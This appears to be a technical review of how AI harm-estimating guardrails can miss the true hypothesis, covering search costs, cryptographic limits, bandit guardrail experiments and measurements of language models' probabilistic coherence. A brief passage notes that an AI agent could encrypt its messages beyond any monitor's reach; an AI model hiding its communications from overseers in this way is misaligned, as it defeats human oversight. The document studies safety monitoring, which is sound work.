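Bengio wants to train a neural network that generalises from the hypotheses it has seen to ones it hasn't, rather than draw blindly from the prior. The computation needed to find the truth then depends on the probability that the network gives it. *The New AI* states the corresponding rule for Levin search, where the time needed to find a program is its running time divided by the probability that the searcher's initial bias gives it.

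Suppose the true hypothesis has a prior mass of 2⁻⁶⁰, but a trained proposer gives it a probability of 2⁻²⁰. Finding it takes about a million draws on average, and three million draws give about a 95% chance of success. A large network might produce only 1,000 draws a second, so a million would take about 17 minutes. If the proposer instead gave the hypothesis a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰, finding it would take about 35 years on average at the same rate.

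The proposer may also give the truth less probability than the prior does, for example because every document in its training data is written as if casings don't crack. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) proves a related lower bound for language models that learn from feedback. In the worst case, the number of samples must grow with a coverage coefficient, which is large when the original model gives good answers little probability. In the paper's hard example, the only way to avoid this is a brute-force search over the model's parameters, which takes computation exponential in their number.

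A proposer that reduces a 60-bit search to 20 bits has to get the other 40 bits from somewhere. *The program is still there* (Silva, 2026, preprint) proves a version of this for methods that learn about a candidate program only through its score. Under certain conditions, each bit of knowledge built into the search removes at most one bit of the remaining work. For a cracked casing, engineering textbooks can supply the knowledge. A kind of failure that nobody has described is harder to propose, because the proposer has to work it out from more general knowledge or from clues in the data.

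### When near misses help

A lock with 60 two-position switches takes at most 60 flips to open if each switch clicks when it is in the right position. If nothing happens until all 60 are right, opening it takes about 2⁵⁹ attempts on average. In a search for hypotheses, the score can give feedback like the clicks, since a partly correct theory often explains the data better than a completely wrong one.

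Silva measures this with what he calls the coupling width, the largest number of choices in a program that have to change together before the score moves. For one family of programs with k unknown two-way choices and coupling width κ, the best possible search scores 1 + (k/κ)(2^κ − 1)/2 candidates on average. With 60 choices, this gives:

| Coupling width | Average number of candidates scored |
|---|---|
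| 1 | 31 |
| 10 | 3,070 |
| 20 | 1.6 million |
| 30 | 1.1 billion |
| 60 | 5.8 × 10¹⁷ |

All five searches have the same 60 unknown bits. The prior mass of a hypothesis therefore doesn't determine how hard it is to find, and the times in the earlier table apply only when nearly correct hypotheses score no better than other wrong ones.

Silva's own search system, which also infers parts of programs directly from their structure, can be much faster than random draws. In under ten minutes on one Apple M2 computer, it found a 74.5-bit program that generates a chaotic sequence from the cellular automaton Rule 30. Random draws at a billion a second would take about 850,000 years to find it. However, Silva had used Rule 30 while developing the system, and it recovered only 606 of the 2,095 distinct sequences in the whole test.

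Many theories about harm probably score better than their rivals even when they are only partly right. For example, a theory that a pump leaks may have the wrong leak rate and still fit the gauge readings better than a theory with no leak. Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard family of sampling methods, relies on this. It makes small random changes to its current hypothesis and tends to keep those that improve the score. But Jain, Deleu and colleagues (2023), in *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, note that crossing from one good region to another can take exponentially long when the regions are small and far apart. They present flow networks as an alternative.

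A designer could also train a scorer to judge half-written hypotheses, so that the search abandons bad ones early. According to *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026), if the scorer is only approximately right, the worst-case sampling time still grows exponentially with the length of the answer.

In some problems, a hypothesis that is almost right predicts no better than chance. Suppose a plant shuts down whenever an odd number of certain valves are open, and a learner has to work out which of 100 valves count. If the valves open and close at random, a guess that is wrong about one valve predicts the shutdowns correctly half the time, and so does a guess that is wrong about fifty. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of valves, and the learner can't use the accuracy of wrong guesses to choose which set to try next.

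This problem, known as learning parity, is nonetheless easy with the right method. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), a survey, explains that each record is a linear equation in the unknown valves, so Gaussian elimination (the school method for solving simultaneous equations) finds the answer quickly. Slightly more than 100 records are usually enough. But if a small share of the records are wrong at random, elimination fails and nobody knows a fast replacement.

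Neural networks learn parities badly even when the records contain no errors. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, prove that a standard kind of gradient training on networks with one hidden layer learns nothing meaningful about any fixed parity above a certain size. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) describes an explanation from earlier work, that the gradient is nearly the same whichever parity is true. It also shows that gradient training can learn parities if the network starts from specially prepared weights. Flow networks also learn by gradient descent, so they might have similar trouble, but these theorems are about other kinds of network.

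### Hypotheses that no fast method can find

Learning theory separates the amount of data a learner needs from the amount of computation. The 2025 survey gives a simple formula for the data. Suppose one of |H| hypotheses labels every example correctly, and the examples are independent. With probability at least 1 − δ, any hypothesis that fits all of

m = (1/ε) · ( ln |H| + ln(1/δ) )

examples will be wrong on at most a fraction ε of new ones. If there are 2³⁰⁰ hypotheses and both ε and δ are 1%, about 21,000 examples are enough. The formula assumes that the learner can find a hypothesis that fits, and doing so may be impossible in practice.

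The strongest evidence for this comes from cryptography. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is thought to be an example, because nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. No one has proved that one-way functions exist, but most of modern cryptography depends on them.

A theorem that Impagliazzo and Levin published in 1990 connects one-way functions to posterior sampling. It concerns fast processes that use hidden random bits (the hypothesis) to produce an output (the data). Given the output, a universal extrapolator samples hidden bits with approximately the right posterior probabilities. *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (2026) states a version of the theorem in which fast extrapolators exist for all such processes, at infinitely many problem sizes, exactly when one-way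 functions do not exist. So if one-way functions exist, as cryptography assumes, there are simple, fast processes whose posterior no fast sampler can approximate.

*On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020) proves that universal extrapolation is infeasible exactly when it is hard, for typical strings, to compute the length of the shortest program that prints the string within a time limit. Silva adds that if one-way functions exist, there is a family of sequences that all have short, fast programs, but any given fast method fails to find such a program for almost all of them.

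These results don't show that theories about pumps are hard to find. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, a survey by Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), reports that learning is intractable under cryptographic conjectures when the class of possible explanations is very broad, and that narrower tasks are more likely to have efficient solutions. Nothing encrypts the effects of metal fatigue, but an AI agent could encrypt its messages. A theory that predicts those messages exactly would have to include the key, which no feasible search would recover. Someone using a theory without the key could still treat encrypted messages as a warning sign.

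The cryptographic results conflict with the hope that a large enough network could sample from the posterior over all programs. A designer has to either restrict the hypotheses, which can exclude the true one, or accept that the sampler will fail on some of them.

### Why a sampler's own draws do not reveal what it misses

Bengio explains why missing modes are harder to correct than spurious hypotheses or inaccurate probabilities. The network samples spurious hypotheses itself, so checking its samples against the data can expose them and provide a training signal. The training error shows roughly how inaccurate the probabilities are. A missing hypothesis could also be corrected by checking it against the data, but only if the network sampled it.

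If a system draws N hypotheses independently and none of them predicts a burst, this shows only that the sampler's probability q of drawing such a hypothesis is at most about 3/N, with 95% confidence. The chance of N draws without one is (1 − q)^N, which is below 5% once q exceeds about 3/N. Silva uses a bound of this kind to check his system for false discoveries. The system accepted none of 201 shuffled sequences that should have had no pattern, so the upper bound on its rate of false acceptances is 1.48%.

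That works for Silva because the rate he wants is a property of his own system. A harm estimator needs the posterior mass of the hypotheses it hasn't sampled, but 3/N limits only the sampler's probability of drawing them. If none of a million draws predicts a burst, the sampler's mass on hypotheses that do is at most three in a million, but their posterior mass could still be 50%. To bound the posterior mass, a designer would need to know how far it can exceed the sampler's probability. If the ratio were never more than 1,000, the unsampled posterior mass would be at most 0.3%, but nobody can check the ratio for hypotheses that haven't been sampled.

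Chatterjee and Diaconis give an example in which every ordinary check passes. There are a billion hypotheses, and the proposal draws each with equal probability. The posterior puts slightly more than half its mass on one hypothesis and spreads the rest evenly, but a million draws have only a 0.1% chance of including that one. If they miss it, all the weights are equal, as they would be in a perfect sample.

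They also prove that a common test, which declares success when the estimated variance is small, will usually pass at some sample size that depends only on the chosen tolerance, not on how hard the problem is. The sample size in the proof is extremely large, but the estimated error was already misleading in a small example with up to a million draws. They propose checking the largest weight's share of the total instead. This works in many natural cases, but it also wrongly passes in the example with a billion hypotheses.

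A designer might instead test whether the data contain regularities that the current hypotheses don't explain, but an efficient, general test is unlikely to exist. Goldberg and colleagues describe many results in which a procedure for distinguishing structured data from random data is enough to build a learning algorithm. An efficient universal test for undiscovered structure would therefore make possible the general learning that cryptographic conjectures rule out. A designer can still test for particular kinds of structure, for example by checking whether errors in forecasts about a pump depend on temperature.

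### Exploration in flow networks

Flow networks allow more exploration than many samplers. The flow conditions have to hold on every path, so training can use paths from any source. It can mix in random steps, return to good hypotheses the network found earlier, or work backwards from a known hypothesis to the paths that build it.

Purely random exploration is unlikely to find a hypothesis that requires many specific choices. If one training path in ten consists of random choices, and the true hypothesis requires 60 particular yes-or-no choices, a path reaches it with a probability of about 0.1 × 2⁻⁶⁰. To do better, exploration has to use partial credit or outside knowledge.

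Recent work tries to direct exploration towards hypotheses that a network has missed. *Boosted GFlowNets* (2025) trains networks one after another and rewards each for covering what the previous ones left out. A later network still has to reach an uncovered hypothesis before it can learn from that reward. In the genome-design experiment described earlier, Younis and colleagues divided the space among 64 networks, which helped, but the networks still missed most of the known optima. In a blind search, 64 times as many draws would reach hypotheses only six bits less probable.

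Bengio also suggests searching specifically for hypotheses that predict harm, by training the network to sample from the posterior conditional on harm. This could make such hypotheses much easier to find. After the 22 gauge readings, about one posterior draw in 900 is "casing cracked", compared with almost one in three conditional on a burst. But the same network produces both kinds of sample, so Bengio expects a hypothesis missing from one to be missing from the other. This is an advantage if the system also chooses its own actions with that network, because it couldn't deliberately exploit a danger that its guardrail misses. It could still cause the harm by accident, and a separate agent's model might include the danger.

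The cautious estimate is even harder to compute. Bengio and colleagues (2024) say that approximating the plausible set is much more difficult than approximating the posterior, and they list efficient search for a cautious theory as an open problem. If the true theory takes 300 bits to describe, the threshold α must be below 5 × 10⁻⁹³, so even a perfect posterior sampler might need about 2 × 10⁹² draws to produce a theory near the cutoff.

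### How a missed hypothesis differs from an absent one

A missed hypothesis and an absent one lead to the same estimate at any given moment, but more computing time can find the missed one. Each doubling of that time adds only one bit in a blind search, though the gain can be much larger if the search rewards near misses. Bengio compares this extra search to AlphaGo, which improved on its network's first judgement of a Go position by searching through possible continuations. A harm estimator could likewise keep sampling hypotheses before it allows an unusual action.

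A person, a document or another AI system can also supply a hypothesis that the search missed. If an inspector suggests a cracked casing, the program can score that hypothesis on all the past data with one evaluation instead of 2⁶⁰ draws. Further training can then make the network more likely to propose cracks in other pumps. A space built from language and code has the practical advantage that people can contribute hypotheses without redesigning the system. If "casing cracked" were absent from the space, a designer would first have to extend the space and choose a prior for the new hypothesis.

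A supplied hypothesis doesn't always change the decision. If the inspector suggests a crack when the program has only the 22 gauge readings, the average estimate of the risk rises from 0.12% to 0.18%, and the program still lets the pressure rise. If the program also has the noise from the microphone, the estimate rises to 26% and it blocks the action. An estimator that takes the worst case over the plausible set, with α = 0.0005 as before, would put the risk at 50% as soon as the inspector suggested the crack.

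## Experiments with learners that search over programs and sentences

In the real world, nobody has a complete list of theories, so it is hard to measure how often a search misses the true one. This is easier to measure in experiments where the researchers choose the hidden rule. The learner can weigh every theory in the smallest of these experiments, but depends on a language model to suggest candidates in the larger ones.

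### A bandit with 1,024 theories

Bengio and colleagues tested their 2024 harm bounds on a simulated bandit, a gambling machine whose ten arms give different random rewards. Each arm has each of ten features with probability one half, and the agent can see which features each arm has. An arm's average reward is the number of its features that are on a hidden list, and rewards vary around this average with a standard deviation of 1. The list could be any of the 1,024 subsets of the ten features, and the agent starts by giving each subset the same probability.

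If a reward exceeds a fixed level, the machine explodes, which counts as harm and ends the episode. The agent favours arms with high expected rewards, so its goal conflicts with safety. Each guardrail compares an estimate of the risk with a limit, such as 10%. An episode also ends if the guardrail rejects every arm, or after 25 steps. The results are averages over 10,000 episodes.

| Estimate that the guardrail compares with the limit | Deaths | Reward |
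|---|---|---|
| Risk under the true theory, which a real guardrail couldn't know | Almost none with a low limit, many with a limit of 10% | Generally higher than with the posterior average |
| Average risk over the posterior | None with a low limit, many with a higher one | Generally lower than with the true theory |
| Risk under the theory with the largest product of posterior and risk (Proposition 3.3) | Few | Low |
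| Highest risk in the plausible set (Proposition 4.5), α near 0 | Few | Low |
| Highest risk in the plausible set, α near 1 | Many | Higher, until early deaths start to reduce it |

Even the guardrail that used the true hypothesis allowed many deaths at the 10% limit, because the limit applies to each action separately. If each of 25 actions has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion is about 93%. With intermediate values of α, the plausible-set guardrail performed much like the posterior average.

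The true theory is guaranteed to stay in the plausible set with 95% probability only if α is below 0.05/1,024, or about 5 × 10⁻⁵. With α that small, the set starts with all 1,024 theories, including the one in which every feature yields reward. The explosion level in the experiment is the expected average reward of the best arm, about 4.1. If every feature yields reward, an arm with three features has a 13% chance of exceeding that level, so a guardrail with a 10% limit would allow only arms with two features or fewer. About 57% of episodes have no such arm and would end before the agent had done anything.

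Data would shrink the set only slowly. A theory that is wrong about a single feature predicts an average reward that is off by 1 for about half the arms. If the agent chose arms at random, such a theory would typically take about 40 steps to drop out of the set, and an episode has only 25 steps.

A larger α makes the guardrail more useful but weakens its protection. Once α exceeds 1/1,024, or about 0.001, the theorem guarantees nothing in this experiment. Bengio and colleagues found that with larger values of α, the cautious estimate was still at least as high as the true risk much more often than the theorem requires. But when an action's true risk was 50%, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low. The overestimates were for less dangerous actions, where they are less useful.

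The guardrails were tested under ideal conditions. The true theory had a prior probability of 1 in 1,024, the computer evaluated all 1,024 theories, and each theory gave an exact likelihood. Because no hypothesis was missing from the hypothesis space or skipped in the computation, the deaths and the overcaution came from the limited data and the way each guardrail used the posterior.

### Rules in English

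No program can list every rule that can be stated in English, so Ellis (2023), in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, had a language model suggest rules after seeing some examples and used a separate calculation to weigh them. In the number game, a learner sees a few numbers from a hidden set and judges which other numbers up to 100 belong to it. The language model suggests 50 to 100 rules, such as "powers of two", and translates each into a short Python program that lists the numbers that fit.

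The calculation assumes that the examples are random draws from the hidden set, so they are more probable under a small set that contains them all than under a large one. Suppose the examples are 16, 8, 2 and 64. There are six powers of two from 2 to 64 and 50 even numbers up to 100. Ignoring a small allowance for noise, the examples are therefore (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800, times as probable under "powers of two from 2 to 64" as under "even numbers".

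With 50 to 100 suggestions from the language model, the learner closely matched the average judgement of eight people. It matched them poorly when the language model made its suggestions without seeing the examples. DreamCoder, an earlier system that learns programs, considered 10,000 hypotheses and also matched them less closely. These comparisons measure agreement with people, since the number game has no single right answer.

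Ellis's second test, which did have right answers, used 112 logical concepts about coloured shapes, such as "the largest blue object". With 100 new suggestions after each batch of examples, the learner's accuracy was within 3% of people's. A comparison program searched a formal language with 28 building blocks, making about a billion proposals that covered about 45,000 distinct concepts.

Ellis then added two concepts, "shapes with the majority colour" and "shapes with the least common colour". The English-based learner, which considered a few hundred hypotheses, learned the first after two batches of examples and the second after four, while people needed two and three. The comparison program considered a billion, but it could learn neither concept however long it ran, because its building blocks couldn't express them.

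This supports using a larger hypothesis space, but both new concepts are ordinary ideas that probably appear many times in a language model's training data. Ellis points out that the method approximates the posterior well only if the suggestions cover much of its mass. The learner gives zero weight to any rule that is not among the suggestions, so it uses an effective prior in the sense described earlier.

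Piriyakulkij and colleagues (2024), in *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning*, also let the learner choose its own experiments. The task is a version of Zendo, a game about hidden rules for arrangements of coloured blocks. The learner sees one arrangement that follows the rule, then builds seven more and is told whether each one does. Finally, it judges whether eight test arrangements follow the rule.

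The learner uses sequential Monte Carlo, which keeps a pool of weighted hypotheses, here rules, and updates it as data arrive. After each experiment, a language model revises the rules that fit worst and leaves the best ones unchanged. The learner then reweights all the rules and replaces the bad ones with copies of the good ones. It scored 6.55 out of 8 on the test arrangements, where guessing would score 4. People averaged 5.26, and a language model that played the game directly scored 4.60.

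In another set of 20 tasks, the learner had to work out which objects activate a machine. It gave the correct answers an average probability of 92% across all combinations of eight objects, but it got every combination right in only 35% of the tasks. No other method in the comparison exceeded 15%. A high average would not make a harm estimator safe if its remaining errors included the one dangerous combination.

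Piriyakulkij and colleagues also tested the Zendo rule "the majority of blocks is red", which an earlier formal language designed for the game couldn't express. Their learner and human players each got it right 30% to 40% of the time. Including the rule in the hypothesis space made success possible, but the learner still usually failed. Some failures may be due to the search and others to the small number of experiments, but the success rate alone doesn't show how many are due to each.

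The learner's score also depended on how the experiments were chosen. It scored 6.55 when it chose the experiment it expected to be most informative, and 5.84 when experiments were chosen at random. The language model was good at suggesting rules, but when it chose the experiments on its own, the score was only 4.72.

### Whole simulators as hypotheses

More recent systems use longer programs as hypotheses. *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* (Wahl, Schenk and colleagues, 2026) presents ModelSMC, which applies sequential Monte Carlo to simulators that can run to hundreds of lines of code. In each round, a language model rewrites some of the programs using written feedback on their ancestors' performance. The system weights each program by the probability that program assigns to the data, and replaces low-weight programs with copies of high-weight ones.

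The weighted programs provably converge to the true posterior as their number grows, under assumptions that include the language model being able to produce every program with positive posterior probability. Any positive chance is enough, even if the program is unlikely to appear in practice. Sequential Monte Carlo typically uses between 100 and 100,000 samples, and 100,000 independent attempts would have only about a 10% chance of producing a program that the language model writes once in a million.

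The theorem also assumes a limit on the size of the weights, so no program's posterior can be too many times larger than the probability that the language model proposes it. As the previous section explained, nobody can check that ratio for hypotheses that haven't been proposed. The theorem further assumes exact likelihoods, but the working system estimates them with a neural network. Wahl and colleagues therefore describe the theorem as a result about an idealised version of their method.

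### The Model Discovery Agent

*Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) describes a system that adds new hypotheses when its current ones fit badly. It starts with a small pool of candidate models, each a set of equations with adjustable constants. It fits the constants to the data, assigns each model a weight, and runs the experiment for which the models' predictions differ most. If the leading model's typical error in predicting the observations is too large, the system gives a language model the data, and in some tests the current models' errors, and the language model suggests new equations. The system fits and weights these too, then drops the lowest-ranked models. The language model only writes equations, while ordinary numerical methods calculate all the weights and predictions.

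Exact posterior weights are expensive to compute because they require averaging over all possible values of the constants. In the chemistry tests, Murphy uses an approximation called the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

BIC = N · ln(RSS/N) + C · ln N, with weight proportional to e^(−BIC/2)

Here N is the number of observations, RSS is the sum of the squared errors after scaling, and C is the number of adjustable constants. With 25 observations, each extra constant divides a model's weight by 5, and halving the squared error multiplies the weight by about 5,800. Modest improvements in fit can therefore give one model nearly all the weight.

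The chemistry benchmark contains 57 simulated enzyme reactions. For each one, the system has to find the law that gives the reaction rate from seven quantities, including temperature, acidity and several concentrations. It begins with three observations and chooses up to 22 more. Its pool of candidate laws starts with nine from textbooks and up to 12 suggested by the language model, and each later request to the model asks for six more. Murphy counts a run as a pass if a measure of its prediction error under new conditions is below 0.05. The system passed 74.9% of 171 runs with 20 observations and 78.4% with 25. A rival that combines a language model with evolutionary search for formulas passed 15.8% with either number of observations.

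Another comparison tested the system with and without new suggestions. The version without them could use only the nine textbook laws, which were the true laws in nine of the reactions. After 15 observations, both versions passed every run on those nine reactions. On the other 48, the version with suggestions had a pass rate 39.6 percentage points higher. The experiment didn't measure how much of this gain came from the initial suggestions and how much from the later ones.

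The system often recovers from a missing hypothesis, but it can be very confident before it does. In one reaction that Murphy follows step by step, the system cut its pool from 14 laws to six after eight observations, which it does only when one law has more than 90% of the weight and a median error of at most 5%. After 15 observations the fit was no longer good enough, so the language model suggested more laws, and one that hadn't been in the pool before sharply reduced the error. At eight observations, then, the system had put more than 90% of the weight on a different law.

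The final law can pass the test without being exactly right. After 15 observations of one reaction of this type, the system chose the true law multiplied by three unnecessary factors, and this formula passed. On another reaction, the true rate was proportional to a power of the concentration, so it kept rising with concentration. The system chose a formula that levels off at high concentrations, and it failed the test. A harm estimator using that formula would underestimate the rate at high enough concentrations, which could be dangerous if the reaction gave off heat.

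The check that triggers new suggestions is poorly suited to rare events. It uses the median error so that a few odd readings don't set it off. In a set of 25 errors, 12 could be enormous without pushing the median over the limit. Murphy notes that this can delay the search for new models after a single informative failure. An accident in an otherwise normal record would be such a failure. A harm estimator could use a more sensitive check, though this would produce more false alarms. But no check of past predictions would reveal the cracked casing described earlier.

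The choice of experiments has a similar gap. The system scores a possible experiment x by

V(x) = Σ P(m | D) · (μ_m(x) − μ̄(x))²

where μ_m(x) is model m's prediction and μ̄(x) is the weighted average of all the predictions. On 12 of the chemistry reactions, choosing experiments this way cut the prediction error after 15 observations to about a third of its level with random experiments. But if all the models in the pool make the same mistake about an experiment, its score is zero. If every model in the pool predicts that a pump will hold at high pressure, the system has no reason to test it there, even on a spare pump.

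In Murphy's glucose tests, the true model can't be in the pool, because the data come from a simulator of type 1 diabetes that tracks 13 hidden quantities in a patient's body, while the system's models may have at most six. After six simulated episodes per patient, the system still predicted glucose levels much better than the other methods across 30 virtual patients, but it predicted insulin levels about as well as two simpler methods. This supports Bengio's hope for partial theories, because it shows that a model can be useful without being true.

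The weights did not indicate that the true model was missing. For one virtual patient, a single model had 99.81% of the weight after six episodes, and disagreement between models contributed less than 0.001% of the uncertainty in the glucose forecast. Murphy points out that the system gives no weight to models that nobody has proposed, so it lacks the kind of catch-all hypothesis Shimony suggested.

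The test questions also stayed within the ranges that the system could choose from during learning, which were meals of 20 to 60 grams of carbohydrate and insulin doses of up to 1.5 units. Success on these questions is weak evidence that the system could correctly predict the effects of a 15-unit dose, the sort of prediction a harm estimator would have to make.

A third set of tests, on simulated neurons, shows how much the scorer matters. The neurons behave partly at random, and the system sees only 20 noisy voltage readings per experiment. Here Murphy uses sequential Monte Carlo to estimate the constants, hidden states and weights, but not to search for new equations. Four versions of the system used the same data and the same models suggested by the language model, so better suggestions can't explain the differences in their errors. On one neuron, the version that treated the dynamics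 as random and used sequential Monte Carlo had a normalised error of 0.38, while a version that treated the dynamics as deterministic and used BIC had an error of 7.41.

Murphy also warns that the weights are not calibrated probabilities. The language model may set the permitted range for each constant after seeing the data, and a narrow range around the best fit can make a model look better than it is. This does little harm when predicting typical outcomes, but it matters more for a guardrail that blocks actions above a precise level of risk.

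### Why a rare harm is harder to test

In some problems, a learner can test every candidate hypothesis before relying on it. ARC-AGI-2 is a benchmark of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle has a few pairs of grids that show the effect of a hidden rule, and the solver must work out what the rule does to a new grid. A search program can run any candidate rule on the examples and discard it if a single square is wrong. With ten possible colours, random colouring would reproduce a 10-by-10 grid on average once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts, so a short program that reproduces all the examples is very unlikely to have done so by chance.

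Murphy cites 2024 work by Li and colleagues in which predicting the answer directly did better on some ARC puzzles than first writing a program. But direct prediction produces no rule that the user can run on the examples, so it comes without the check that makes search over programs attractive.

Each test gives much less information when the harm is rare. Suppose one theory puts the chance of an accident at one in 10,000 and another puts it at one in a million. A single safe trial reduces the odds of the more pessimistic theory by only about 0.01%, so reducing them by a factor of 20 would take about 30,000 safe trials. An accident would be far more informative, multiplying the same odds by 100, but the guardrail is supposed to prevent accidents.

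When the harm is more likely in each trial, fewer trials are needed, but each is more dangerous. If a cracked pump bursts half the time under high pressure, one safe trial halves the odds that the casing is cracked. Five safe trials would reduce those odds by a factor of about 32, but a cracked pump would have a 97% chance of bursting during the five trials. The Model Discovery Agent could run 22 experiments on each reaction without a penalty for bad results.

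Simulators can replace some dangerous trials. Murphy notes that the US Food and Drug Administration accepted the original version of the diabetes simulator in place of animal trials for early tests of insulin-control systems. A harm estimator could try a tenfold overdose in the simulator without hurting anyone. But a simulator reproduces only the mechanisms its designers included. If they left out the one that makes the overdose dangerous, the overdose will look safe.

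## Measurements of language models that propose and judge hypotheses

A language model that both proposes and scores hypotheses can be good at judging the ones it lists and still omit an important one, so the two abilities need to be measured separately.

### Do a model's probabilities agree with one another?

In the LawZero design discussed earlier, the predictor can estimate a risk directly or average over possible explanations. By the law of total probability, both routes should give the same answer:

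P(X) = Σ P(z) · P(X | z)

Here X is the event, and the sum runs over the possible explanations z. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested whether current language models satisfy this law without being trained to.

In one type of question, the model reads an inspection log for a pump that has exactly one of three faults: a worn bearing, a cracked impeller or a clogged intake. In response to separate prompts, it estimates the probability that the pump fails within 30 days, the probability of each fault, and the probability of failure given each fault. It never sees its other answers. Other questions concern news sources of unknown reliability, or claims that are true only if several smaller claims are true. Potash generated every question from known probabilities, so he could also compare the answers with the exact values. Seven models answered the same 1,590 prompts.

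He measured the gap between the two routes in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). Suppose a model's direct answer for the risk of a burst is 5.3%, but its average over explanations is 4%. The log-odds are about −2.9 and −3.2, so the gap is 0.3. With a threshold of 5%, the program would block the action based on the direct answer but allow it based on the average. A gap of 0.08 would only raise 4% to 4.3%, which is still below the threshold.

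| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Correlation between gap and error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

Potash measured the persistent gap by asking some questions in three wordings and removing the variation due to wording. The persistent gap can exceed the average gap because it comes from fewer questions and gives large gaps more weight. DeepSeek's answers, for example, agreed almost exactly on most questions but were consistently far apart on a few. For Claude Opus 5.5, Grok and GLM, the data are compatible with no persistent gap. GLM's answers mostly varied with the wording, so averaging its answers across several wordings would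 help. Averaging would not remove the persistent gaps of 0.27 to 0.35 in DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku. A fixed correction wouldn't work either, because the gaps differed from question to question.

Large gaps are a useful warning of error. For every model, the direct answer was on average two to five times as far from the truth when the gap was above 0.5 as when it was at most 0.1. This is partly because two different answers can't both be right. Which answer is closer to the truth depends on the model. On questions with large gaps, Gemini's average was closer than its direct answer 64% of the time, while Haiku's was closer only 28% of the time. A cautious harm estimator could use whichever answer gives the higher risk.

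A small gap is less informative. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers were off by 0.34 log-odds on average, about four times its gap. Part of this error comes from questions that used words like "usually" instead of numbers. Potash also included only questions whose true answers were between 10% and 90%, so the study doesn't show how consistent the models are about the small risks that matter most to a guardrail.

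### When the list of causes is incomplete

Potash supplied the possible explanations in each question. The pump questions stated that exactly one of the listed faults was present, so the models had no reason to look for another. A harm estimator has to find the possible causes itself, and its probabilities can be perfectly consistent with each other even when it has missed a cause.

Suppose a model considers the same three faults before an operator raises the pressure, but a cracked casing is causing the pump's odd behaviour. The table compares this model with one that also considers a cracked casing.

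| Cause | Probability, three causes | Probability, four causes | Chance of a burst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worn bearing | 0.50 | 0.40 | 2% |
| Cracked impeller | 0.30 | 0.24 | 5% |
| Clogged intake | 0.20 | 0.16 | 3% |
| Cracked casing | not considered | 0.20 | 50% |
| **Estimated risk** | **3.1%** | **12.5%** | |

If each model also gives its estimated risk as its direct answer, both have a gap of zero. With a threshold of 5%, the first allows the rise in pressure and the second blocks it. Potash's test doesn't distinguish between them, because it compares a model's answers only with one another.

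Other internal checks have the same limit. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes software that uses language models for hazard analysis. When Claude Opus 4.8 used it to analyse the software itself, the analysis linked all 15 listed hazards to specific unsafe actions and safety requirements. The software creates these links by design, so they are not evidence that the list of hazards is complete.

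A model could still detect that none of the listed explanations fits. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, tested this by removing the correct option from 250 medical exam questions. They told five models to abstain if no option was appropriate, but the models chose a listed answer 55% to 81% of the time. A prompt that encouraged caution reduced the average from about 70% to 48%. Grok 3 improved the most, from 75% to 29%, but became less accurate on questions that had a correct option. All five models are older than the ones Potash tested.

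In open-ended medical conversations, the same models usually responded well to signs of urgency. When important information was missing but nothing looked dangerous, they gave specific advice too early in 73% to 96% of cases. A cracked casing with normal gauge readings would be such a case.

### How often models repeat themselves

*HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) counts the valid hypotheses that a language model misses, using three kinds of problem for which every valid hypothesis can be listed. The model proposes causal diagrams that fit a set of experiments, three-dimensional structures that match a view from above, or logical formulas that fit genetic data. It makes as many proposals as there are valid hypotheses and can see its earlier proposals, so it would find every valid hypothesis if it made no mistakes and never repeated itself.

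On the smaller problems, the best models found nearly all the valid hypotheses. GPT-5 found 99% of the valid diagrams with six variables, and 71% when there were 160 valid diagrams. All its proposals were still valid, but some were repeats. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 also made only valid proposals on the larger problems, where the three models found 58% to 79% of the valid diagrams and structures. On the hardest logic problems, the models found between 11% (Llama 3.3) and 48% (GPT-5) of the valid hypotheses, partly because many of their proposals were invalid.

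More attempts didn't reliably help. With three times as many proposals on the hard logic problems, recovery rose by 1.8 percentage points for Claude Opus 4, but fell by 1.4 for GPT-4o and by 9.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Chen and colleagues explain how this can happen with a simple bound. If K favourite hypotheses have a combined probability α of being drawn, N independent draws find on average at most

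K + N · (1 − α)

different hypotheses. With ten favourites that have 99.9% of the probability, a thousand draws would find at most 11 on average. This is the cost of low proposal probability again, now with evidence that real models concentrate their proposals in this way.

Earlier models' ideas were even more repetitive. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), a language model wrote 4,000 research ideas on a topic, and only about 200 were distinct. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found that human ideas were more varied than ideas from GPT-3 and GPT-4 in all five datasets it examined.

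Repetition remains common when a prompt doesn't ask for variety. In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) asked ten models to write about well-known members of various professions. On average, ten samples from a model contained only 1.9 to 4 different valid names. Together, the models named 2% to 24% of the people on the matching Wikipedia list, depending on the profession. This is weak evidence about harm estimation, since a request for a famous physicist gives a model little reason to name an obscure one.

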